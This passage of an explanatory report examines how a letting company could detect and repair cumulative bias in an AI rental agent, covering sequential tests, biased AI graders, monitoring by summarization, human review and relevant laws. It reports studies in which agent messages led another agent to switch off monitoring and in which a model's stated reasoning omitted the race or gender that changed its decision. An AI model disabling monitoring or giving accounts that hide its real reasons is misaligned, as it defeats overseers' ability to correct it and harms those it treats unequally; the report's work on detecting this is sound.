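| 100 | 33 | 18 | 7.4 |
| 150 | 50 | 27 | 22.0 |

The alarm goes off shortly before the 150th pair. For an 80% chance of detecting this gap, the company needs about 210 pairs if it wants to be able to check the results at any time, compared with about 174 for an ordinary test that it runs once. To watch 40 measures with a 5% chance of any false alarm among them, it can raise the threshold for each one to 40 × 20 = 800. The typical wait for a real alarm then rises from about 150 pairs to about 330.

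A fixed stake is slow to detect bias in an agent that starts out fair and becomes biased later, because the gambler loses money while the agent is fair. After 500 fair pairs her wealth would typically be about 0.006, and she would need about 400 biased pairs to reach 20. Chugg and colleagues have her adjust λ after every pair based on the results so far, so that she stakes little while the agent appears fair. Their method worked with retrained models in tests on credit, census and insurance data. The letting company could also start a new bet after each update. With a threshold of 100 for each bet, the chance of a false alarm across five updates would still be at most 5%.

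The test assumes that the company knows each person's group. If the company guesses the groups, the test still controls false alarms about differences between the groups as labelled, but it takes longer to detect a gap. Because the test compares averages, a legitimate difference between groups, such as a lower average budget, can also set it off. Chugg and colleagues' framework allows the auditor to compare only people who are alike in legitimate respects, for example by pairing people who enquire about flats with similar budgets in mind. The auditor can also test whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance, which avoids alarms about differences too small to matter.

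The final outcome takes up to 90 days, so the company can base the bet on early actions, such as offering a viewing, and check later whether these still predict who gets a flat.

### Automated graders can be biased too

A program can count viewing times, but a company will probably use another language model to judge tone across thousands of messages. The monitoring can then be no more reliable than that model's scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested several ways of raising an alarm during a harmful conversation. All of them kept false alarms under control, but how often they caught real harm depended strongly on whether the scoring model had been trained for that task.

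It helps to score narrow behaviours instead of asking for an overall verdict. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score each chatbot reply for eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the chatbot as better than human company. They wanted to monitor psychological harm, which may develop over many conversations and depends on the user. One affectionate reply may be harmless, so they propose adding up the scores over time instead of treating a single reply as proof of harm. The rental company could score "makes a definite proposal" or "expresses doubt about the enquirer's chances" in the same way.

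The best system used a statistical classifier that needs little compute to pick out likely cases, and sent only those to a language model. On a large collection of real conversations, this cut calls to the language model by 97.1%. Judged against the labels of only one annotator, about 86% of the system's flags were correct, and it found about 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. The researchers had enriched the sample with positive cases, so more of the flags would probably be wrong in ordinary traffic, where such behaviour is rarer.

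A grader's random mistakes mostly hide a gap between groups, but a grader can also create a gap by catching cold replies more often for one group than another. If it flags 80% of the cold replies to one group and 60% of those to another, the agent will appear to treat the first group worse even when it treats both alike.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* shows that this worry is realistic. Call centre staff traditionally review fewer than 5% of calls, and some centres now use language models to grade calls. The researchers had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real transcripts, such as whether the worker had greeted the customer. They then changed details about the worker that should not affect the answers and asked again.

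Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Changing a name to suggest a different ethnicity flipped 6.0% on average, and adding cultural or linguistic cues raised this to 9.7%. Showing the model notes from the worker's past coaching had the largest effect, flipping 16.4%. Information about the customer, such as VIP status, flipped 9.6%, even though the verdicts were about the worker's performance.

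Some of these flips are noise. DeepSeek-R1 changed about 11% of its verdicts when the details changed, but it also changed 9% when nothing did. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 5.4% and 1.3%, so most of its flips weren't noise. A flip rate also doesn't show whether the flips help or hurt a group. If as many verdicts flip in a group's favour as against it, the grader is unreliable but may not create a gap between groups.

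The study looked at bias against the worker being graded, but the letting company has to worry about bias against the enquirer. It should hide names from the grader, as in a matched test, along with stored notes and earlier scores. It should also give the grader identical conversations under different names and have people check a sample of verdicts from each group.

### Reading many conversations at once

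Scores measure only the problems somebody thought to look for. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method for finding others, which Anthropic built for a version of its model Claude that can operate a computer. Some harm from computer use appears only in aggregate. A request to click a button on a website could be a software test or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Nobody can tell which by checking requests one at a time.

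The method works in four steps.

1. A model reduces each interaction to a few hundred words or less, recording what the user wanted and what happened.
2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and describes the overall pattern.
3. It rates the potential harm and cites the interactions that support its view.
4. A person reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, she checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

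Staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals, and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned. But reviewers read the original interactions only when a report looked suspicious, so this process can't show how often a reassuring report was wrong. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), a separate benchmark, found that models monitoring computer-using agents were right only 77% of the time on average, and that hierarchical summaries improved this by up to 13%.

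The letting company would have to adapt the method in two ways. Anthropic groups interactions by user because it is looking for people who misuse the system. To find unequal treatment, the company should instead summarise batches of conversations from different groups, with the groups' identities hidden. The summaries also have to preserve details that could reveal unequal treatment. A free-text summary could describe both a definite and a vague invitation as "The agent invited the enquirer to a viewing". A form with fixed fields, such as "Proposed a specific time: yes or no", would record the difference.

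A model asked to compare two batches will nearly always find some difference, so a difference found this way is only a lead. The investigator should restate it as something that can be counted and test it on new conversations.

Summaries can also expose the people in them. *CanaryBench* (2026), which tests whether summaries of groups of conversations leak personal details, gives the example of landlords who could use leaked information to discriminate. An enquirer may have told the agent about an illness or a divorce, so the landlord who chooses the tenant should never see the monitoring reports. Anthropic applies the same access rules to summaries as to the original conversations.

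### Tracing a gap to its cause

Once the company has confirmed a gap, it can replay stored cases to find the cause. Morla and colleagues define a component's effect as the change in the agent's actions when an investigator alters only the demographic signal reaching that component and runs everything else as before. The rental agent might have a memory, a search tool that finds flats, a model that writes replies and a scheduler that sends them. The investigator could change the name the search tool receives and leave the original name everywhere else. If the agent now mentions more flats, the search tool is part of the problem. The investigator has to run each version several times to allow for the noise floor.

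Switching off one channel at a time to see which removal closes the gap can give badly misleading results when channels overlap. Suppose the agent offers minority enquirers a fixed viewing time 10 percentage points less often than others, and it can infer their background from their name or from a stored note about the language they prefer. The table shows the gap that would remain after hiding one or both, in three invented cases.

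| How the two signals combine | Hide the name | Hide the note | Hide both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds part of the gap | 4 points | 6 points | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 10 points | 10 points | 0 |
| The agent reacts only to both together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either signal alone is enough to produce the gap, removing one at a time leaves the gap in place, so neither seems to matter. If the agent reacts only when both are present, removing either one closes the gap, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the two effects add up to 20 points when the gap is only 10.

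*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) measured how much overlap matters in conversations where messages between AI agents led one of them to break a rule, for example by switching off monitoring. When two messages each gave enough support for the violation on its own, removing the more important one still left violations in 81% of cases. Removing the group of messages that the paper's method selected left violations in 7%. In a task where agents wrote their own messages, 61% of the violations analysed had this overlapping structure. The paper studied rule-breaking, not differences between users, but a user's background is also likely to reach an agent by several routes at once.

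The investigator can detect overlapping signals by testing in both directions. She first hides each signal on its own, then hides them all and restores them one at a time. If no single signal closes the gap when hidden, but restoring one brings the gap back, the signals overlap. With five signals there are only 32 combinations, so she can also test them all.

The parts may not add up to the whole for other reasons too. Morla and colleagues point out that several flip rates can add up to more than 100%, which is impossible for a single flip rate. Similarly, the rental chain's five gaps of 5% add up to 25%, but they compound to an overall shortfall of only 22.6%. The company should therefore avoid claims such as "40% of the gap comes from the search tool" unless it has tested the combinations.

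Asking the model for its reasons is much less reliable than a replay. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide which job candidates to interview. They looked at 63 CVs where changing only the candidate's apparent race or gender had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

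### Repairs that limit the agent's choices

The most dependable repair is often to take a choice away from the agent. The company can write one viewing invitation, with the next two free times filled in automatically, and send it to everyone who asks about an available flat. It can also answer enquiries in the order they arrive and set a time limit for each step. Then the agent can't give a warmer invitation to one group, and the company can confirm this from the log.

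The case for this repair rests mostly on reasoning, because none of the studies above tested it on a working agent. It also has drawbacks, since a fixed message can't answer an unusual question and identical treatment can be worse for somebody who needs help in another language. The company could also close the gap by making the service equally slow for everybody, so it should check that more minority enquirers are getting flats.

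Hiding irrelevant traits is another simple repair. Software can replace each name with a code before the agent reads the message and restore it in the reply. This removes any reaction to the name, but a person's background shows in other ways. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous CVs, models favoured candidates from colleges with mostly Black students over those from mostly white colleges. The shopping study by Seshadri and colleagues suggests that writing style also reveals background.

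For bias that builds up in memory, *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* tested a repair called memory tagging. A second copy of a model, with no memory of its own, inspects the agent's memories and labels any that seem prejudiced with the type and direction of the bias. The agent still sees the memory, but with a warning attached. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this happens when the agent stores a memory or when it retrieves one.)

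With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the inspector, tagging reduced the growth in bias by 43% to 55%, depending on the agent's model and memory design. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the effect ranged from a 31% reduction to an 11% increase. But the inspector only had to find planted remarks that expressed prejudice. It would probably miss the rental agent's note that a man "wants something cheap". A better repair in his case would be to give such notes an expiry date or have the agent ask whether they still apply.

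### Why telling the agent to be fair is not enough

The easiest repair is to add an instruction telling the agent not to discriminate. This can look very effective in a simple test. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. When the model was given little more than a CV, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero.

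They then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Adding details about Meta raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Having the models reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the employer asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

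Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was responsible, but removing it made little difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may react differently. The finding still matters for testing, because an investigator who tried the instruction only on bare CVs would have concluded that it solved the problem.

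Other studies also found modest benefits. In the contact-centre study, instructions about fairness changed the share of flipped verdicts by between −4.2 and +0.3 percentage points across eight models. According to the memory simulation's tables, a fixed instruction reduced the growth in bias by 4% for one model and 15% for another. The instruction also sometimes led the agent to overcompensate in favour of marginalised groups, which created new differences.

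Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average numbers for texts about Black and white people, and for texts about men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differed. While the model was working, they moved its numbers to the midpoint along each direction, so that it could no longer easily use race or gender. This kept the gap below 2.5 points in all their tests and also worked when a college was the only clue to race.

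The four edited models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it, though the supplier could. It also targets a trait that somebody has already identified, so it would not help an enquirer who gets fewer viewings because she writes short messages. The experiments covered only two races and two genders.

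### Testing the repaired agent

The company should rerun the cases that revealed the gap, then test the agent on cases that nobody used while designing the repair. The new test should include the agent's full instructions, its tools and a realistic memory. It should also cover every small action on the list, because a repair can shift the problem to another action. Even if all enquirers now get the same invitation, the agent may still send some of them fewer reminders.

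A bias test should use more than one wording. *DeFrame* (2026) finds that a model's measured bias can differ markedly depending on whether the test expresses the same stereotype in positive or negative terms. A tester might therefore ask the rental agent in one run which enquirers seem likely to be reliable tenants, and in another which seem likely to cause trouble.

The company also needs comparisons both between matched users and between real groups. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) notes that the two capture different harms and can conflict. An agent that ignores names will pass a matched test on names, even if one group gets fewer flats because of how its members write. An agent could also treat one group's names worse but give extra help to people writing in a second language, and the group averages might still be equal.

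Showing that a repair has worked takes much more data than finding the original problem. In the invented example, about 1,130 enquirers per group were enough to detect the gap in completed applications. If the repair removed three quarters of that gap, detecting the rest would take about 19,400 per group. A company that repeated its original test would probably find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the gap had gone. It should decide beforehand how large a remaining gap would still be a problem, and test for a gap of that size with matched cases, which need far fewer runs. It can start a new bet on real enquirers from the day the repaired agent goes live.

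## Where human review should sit, and what the law asks

Once monitoring has revealed a problem, somebody has to look at the evidence and have the power to change the agent. A review point is a step where a person or a separate system checks the agent's work and can change it. Companies often put one before each action and require a person to approve it. This makes sense for an action that could do serious damage on its own, such as deleting a database, but it is a poor way to find harm that builds up over many actions that each look harmless.

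### Five places for a reviewer

Suppose the letting company handles 10,000 enquiries a year, half from each group, and its agent takes 200 actions in each case, counting searches, stored notes and messages. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on every action would need about 16,700 hours a year, the working time of about ten people. The table compares this with four other review points. All the figures are invented.

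| Review point | What the reviewer sees | Hours a year | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One message, search or note | 16,700 | She approves out of habit, and each message looks fine |
| Each finished case | One person's whole trajectory | 1,670 (10 minutes each) | It comes too late for that person |
| Cases picked by risk | The trajectories most likely to have gone wrong | 170 (500 cases, 20 minutes each) | It misses whatever the risk rule leaves out |
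| Settings before release | Instructions, tools and test results | 240 (six releases, 40 hours each) | It misses problems that nobody thought to test |
| Outcomes across all cases | Gaps between groups, and between what people asked for and got | 190 (monthly, 16 hours each) | It is slow and needs many cases |

Someone who read all two million actions would not see a gap between groups, because the gap shows only in who gets which message. If ten people split the work, each would see only a tenth of the messages. A reviewer could find the gap by counting who got a fixed viewing time, but a program can do that from the logs in seconds.

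Reading whole cases doesn't solve this either. In the invented figures, 4,225 of the 5,000 minority enquirers never complete an application. If both groups completed applications at the same rate, that number would be 4,000. The extra 225 are about one in 19 of those who don't complete one, and nothing in the files shows which people they are. But case review is good at finding harm within one long relationship. A reviewer who read eight months of messages to the man with the budget note could see his list of flats getting shorter.

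Settings matter because one line can affect every case. A reviewer can take a few seconds to read an instruction to mention furnished flats first, and removing it changes all 10,000 conversations. But no setting will include an instruction to be cooler to people with certain names, so the reviewer also needs the results of matched tests.

Only the review of outcomes can establish that a group gets fewer flats. Statistical alarms can do the counting, but a person has to judge whether the difference is legitimate and what to do about it.

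### People approve most of what an agent asks

Much of the evidence on approval habits comes from coding agents, which ask programmers for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the high rate alone proves little. In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a session in which one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

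Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces most of the requests. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, also describe people who stop reading carefully after enough requests, but they too were introducing an automated alternative for the coding tool Cursor.

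Many users stop reviewing altogether. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the figure at over 40% for people who have used it for 750 sessions. Some of these users may have good reason to trust the agent more, rather than being careless.

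A supervisor of rental messages would probably do worse than the testers, because a vague invitation to a viewing doesn't look dangerous the way a harmful command does.

People seem to pay more attention when they review larger pieces of work. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This may be because plans give people more to disagree with, but the difference is still a reason to have people review a few important things, such as the agent's instructions, instead of hundreds of messages a day.

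### When a person takes over

In another kind of review, a person watches the agent and takes over when a conversation goes badly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with this arrangement on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. The experiment involved 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Of the workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that handled some standard enquiries. They could take over whenever they wanted, and monitoring software passed them chats that seemed to be failing. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves.

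Customers rated chats eligible for the agent 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale when the worker had an agent, but they were not significantly more likely to come back with the same problem within a week. The researchers then sorted 11,069 chats the agent had started by how a person became involved, and matched each with a similar chat that a person had handled from the start.

| Who stepped in | Share of chats | Difference in rating | Difference in repeat contacts |
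|---|---|---|---|
| A worker, after software detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | −0.01 | +0.4 points |
| A worker, after software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| A worker, on their own initiative | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 points |
| Nobody | 35.0% | −0.86 | −0.6 points |

Workers could rescue a chat when the agent had hit a problem it couldn't solve, although these chats took about a fifth longer. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. They sent these customers 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure, and did less to find information and offer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the software brought workers in too late, when they saw little chance of recovery. Pay may have contributed too, because workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves but, as the paper describes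 it, only a volume-based rate on the agent's chats.

The researchers randomised which workers had the agent, but not who stepped in or when. Chats are in the second row because the customer became frustrated, while many of the matched chats had customers who never did. Some of the frustrated customers would have given a low rating whoever had answered them. The case for stepping in early is therefore plausible but unproven. It also rests on an agent from 2024.

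The last row matters most for cumulative harm. In over a third of the chats, neither the software nor the supervisor identified a reason to step in, yet the ratings gap with human-handled chats was almost as large as it was for frustrated customers. Only about one in six chats in the whole experiment received a rating, but the difference is large and statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the agent's communication style. A review that starts only when a conversation visibly goes wrong will miss a fault that makes every conversation slightly worse.

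### An overloaded reviewer

A company could also have other AI agents do the reviewing. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated a disaster in which patients needed scarce hospital beds. The patients in each of 2,304 pairs had the same injuries and story but differed in one trait, such as nationality, religion or body type. In half of the runs, a single call to GPT-4o-mini assessed the patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision. In the other half, nine copies of the model divided these jobs, and two of them only audited.

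Dividing the work among nine agents did not significantly change how often the two patients in a pair got different outcomes (6.1% of pairs, compared with 6.9% for one agent; p = 0.498). But the single agent flagged under 1% of its own decisions, while separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on which of five rules they applied.

The auditors missed more biased outcomes when they had too many cases to review. With unlimited capacity, they reviewed every biased outcome and missed 18.4%. When they could review only one case per round, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased outcomes, and 43.8% of the total went undetected. They caught a similar share of the biased outcomes they did review, 81.6% with unlimited capacity and 85.7% with the limit. Arslan then sorted the queue so that the auditors first saw denials and decisions whose written reasons mentioned a protected trait. Still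 limited to one case per round, they reviewed 91.7% of the biased outcomes.

These percentages rest on few cases, matching 21 of 32 biased pairs reviewed before the change and 22 of 24 after it. The rise in the share caught, from 56.2% to 79.2%, could be due to chance (p = 0.092). Arslan used one small model from 2024. The paper reports no runs in which both patients were identical, so some of the "bias" may be noise. It also doesn't count false alarms, and an auditor who flags many decisions will catch some biased ones by luck.

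A reviewer with a long queue will probably still miss cases she never opens, and sorting the queue should help. But Arslan's sorting rule would be useless for the rental agent, because the agent never denies anyone anything and has no reason to mention race. The company needs warning signs suited to its own process, such as an enquirer who stopped writing after a vague invitation even though viewing times were free.

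### Laws that start from a decision

Several laws require human review, an audit or a notice, but most apply only to decisions about a person. The table lists these laws first, then three that regulate conduct.

| Law | What it applies to | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions that a machine makes alone | In force since 2018 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Tools that score or classify people for jobs and promotions | Enforcement began in July 2023 |
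| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order delays enforcement |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Technology that replaces human decision-making | Take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | A list of sensitive uses | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses |
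| US Fair Housing Act | Discrimination in letting and selling homes | In force since 1968 |
| US hostile-environment law | Harassment, judged as a whole | Established in Supreme Court rulings since 1986 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Manipulative design of online platforms | In full application since February 2024 |

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it affects them seriously. The article could apply to the rental example even though a human landlord picks the tenants. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. If the rental agent ranked applicants and landlords nearly always took the first, the ranking would probably count too. The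 court also wrote that "decision" can include several acts that affect a person in various ways. A lawyer could use this to argue that the agent's small actions together make up a decision, although the case concerned a single score. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so it is worth checking the current text before relying on it.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to compare results between groups every year, a comparison that is the right kind of evidence for a cumulative effect. But the law covers only hiring and promotion tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation, so it would not cover a recruiting agent that wrote less friendly emails to some candidates without scoring anyone.

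California's rules are narrower than Colorado's. Earlier drafts went further, but the final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. A system falls outside the rules if a person understands its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules also apply only to the "provision or denial" of housing and other services, and an enquirer who stops writing has been neither provided with a service nor denied one.

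### Colorado's law and the rental agent

*Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) is the decision-based law that comes closest to covering the rental agent. It covers residential leases, and its definition of a consequential decision includes any "decision, determination, or action" that relates to a person's access to one. It exempts routine scheduling, administrative routing and customer service triage, but only if they don't materially influence access. Sending vaguer viewing invitations to one group might count as routine scheduling unless it leads people to miss out on flats, so the company can't be sure it is exempt without measuring the cumulative effect.

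The statute's requirements might not apply to the agent for other reasons. The statute excludes search, marketing and "differentiated product recommendations" without any such condition, and this exclusion may cover listing furnished flats first. It also excludes tools that answer consumers' questions or make recommendations in ordinary language, if nobody intends or markets them for use in consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. And people can request human review only after an "adverse outcome", which means a decision that denies or restricts something or imposes worse terms. Someone who gave up after a lukewarm reply couldn't request review, because there would be no such decision.

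Draft rules from October 2026 would presume that a system influenced a decision about a person if the decision-maker reviewed the system's output about that person and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but programmers' approval habits suggest that agreement is also poor evidence of independent thought. The draft lets a company rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The presumption wouldn't help most enquirers, because the landlord never reads the agent's messages to them.

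Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments that its 2024 law would have required, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Those were the parts of the earlier law most likely to make a company examine its results across all cases.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new law, and can't do so yet. The final rules are due by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. But Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the earlier law in court, and an April 2026 order also covers its replacement. Under the terms quoted in Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the final rules to request an injunction,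 and the state can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also protects companies from later enforcement over anything they did before that date, according to the passage quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight, among other duties, for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The list names recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, but not private renting.

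Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, even a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". One way to qualify for this exemption is to perform only a narrow procedural task. A recruiting agent's maker could describe scheduling, reminders and document checks as narrow tasks, even though together they may affect who finishes an application.

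Orrick report that the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. This could make audits easier, because a company that doesn't know its enquirers' backgrounds may gain a clearer way to find out.

### Laws about conduct

A landlord or letting agent can break American housing law without making a decision about an applicant. The Fair Housing Act prohibits them from refusing to rent to someone because of race, religion, sex, disability or certain other traits, and also from making a home unavailable in some other way or giving worse service for the same reasons. A 1989 federal regulation on steering prohibits discouraging people from viewing a home because of such a trait, exaggerating the home's drawbacks to them or failing to mention its good features. Several items on the rental agent's list of small actions could therefore be illegal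 even though the agent never refuses anyone.

Matched tests can also be used in these cases. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue over false information about vacant flats, even though she had never intended to rent one.

The Act covers unequal treatment, so it would not stop the company from steering everybody towards furnished flats. It is also harder to apply if the agent gives less help to people who write short messages, and one group happens to write more of them. The claim would then depend on disparate impact, where a rule or practice harms one group more without singling it out. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in housing in 2015, but the federal government has been withdrawing support for the same principle in employment law.

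Hostile-environment law is the clearest example of a law under which small acts count together. An employee can bring a claim over harassment even if no single incident would justify one. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), the Supreme Court explained that such claims rest on the cumulative effect of individual acts, which may take place over years. The employee can include incidents that fall outside the time limit for filing, as long as one act that contributed to the hostile environment falls within it.

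This reasoning would suit an agent's trajectory, but the law itself would rarely help an enquirer. The conduct has to be severe or pervasive, and a series of polite but vague messages is neither. The victim must also have experienced the environment as hostile, which an enquirer can't have done without knowing that others got a warmer reply.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A breach doesn't have to involve a decision about a person or a comparison between groups, so the article could apply to steering that affects everyone. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it found the design of X's paid blue checkmarks deceptive. But the article covers services that publish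 other people's content, and it exempts small firms. It might cover a website where many landlords advertise, but it would not cover a company that lets its own flats, which is more likely to fall under the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices.

The AI Act also prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An extra £200 a month in rent might not count as significant harm.

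### A layout for the rental agent

The company should put most of its reviewers' time into settings and outcomes, because one person reviewing these can find or fix a problem that affects thousands of cases.

**Before each release**, a reviewer with the power to block it reads every change to the agent's instructions, tools and memory rules, along with the results of matched tests and steering tests.

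**Every month**, she compares outcomes between groups and checks whether people paid more than necessary for what they asked for. She can order a repair or restore the previous version. Her pay shouldn't depend on how many furnished flats the company lets.

Every week, case reviewers read about ten cases picked by risk and seven picked at random. The risk rule should pick cases early enough to help, for example when an enquirer has gone quiet but the flat is still free, or when the agent has asked twice for the same document. The random cases are meant to reveal faults that nobody thought to count. Reviewers read about 350 random cases a year, which would usually be enough to detect a gap of 15 percentage points between two groups of equal size.

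A few actions, such as telling someone that she doesn't qualify or closing an unfinished application, need a person's approval before the agent takes them. If one action in a thousand needs approval, there will be about eight requests per working day, few enough to read properly.

Any enquirer should also be able to ask for a person, whether or not the law requires it. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is a good standard. Under it, the reviewer needs training, access to the original evidence and the authority to overrule the system, and must not simply accept its output.

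At 20 minutes per case and two minutes per approval, the scheduled work takes about 780 hours a year, or less than half of one full-time job.

### The case against it

With this layout, some people lose flats before anyone notices. The company needs nearly three months of enquiries to detect the hypothetical gap in completed applications. By then, the gap has left the minority group with about 50 fewer completed applications and 20 fewer flats. Having a person approve every message wouldn't have prevented these losses, but sending everyone the same fixed invitation from the start might have.

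The monthly review is also of little use to a small company. A company with 500 enquirers a year from each group would need more than two years to detect the same gap. It would have to rely on tests before release, or on its supplier to combine results from many customers.

Software might make the trade-off unnecessary, since a program can check all two million actions at little cost. The company should use one to check anything it can define exactly, such as whether the agent offered a free viewing time. Judging tone or helpfulness would still require a language model, which might be biased in its grading.

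Finally, everyone in this arrangement works for the letting company, which earns more when people rent furnished flats. A reviewer who finds that the agent is steering people towards them has to persuade her employer to give up that income. An outside auditor with access to the logs and the profit figures would be better able to insist on a change. But of the laws that depend on a decision, only New York City's requires an independent bias audit, and it doesn't apply to housing.
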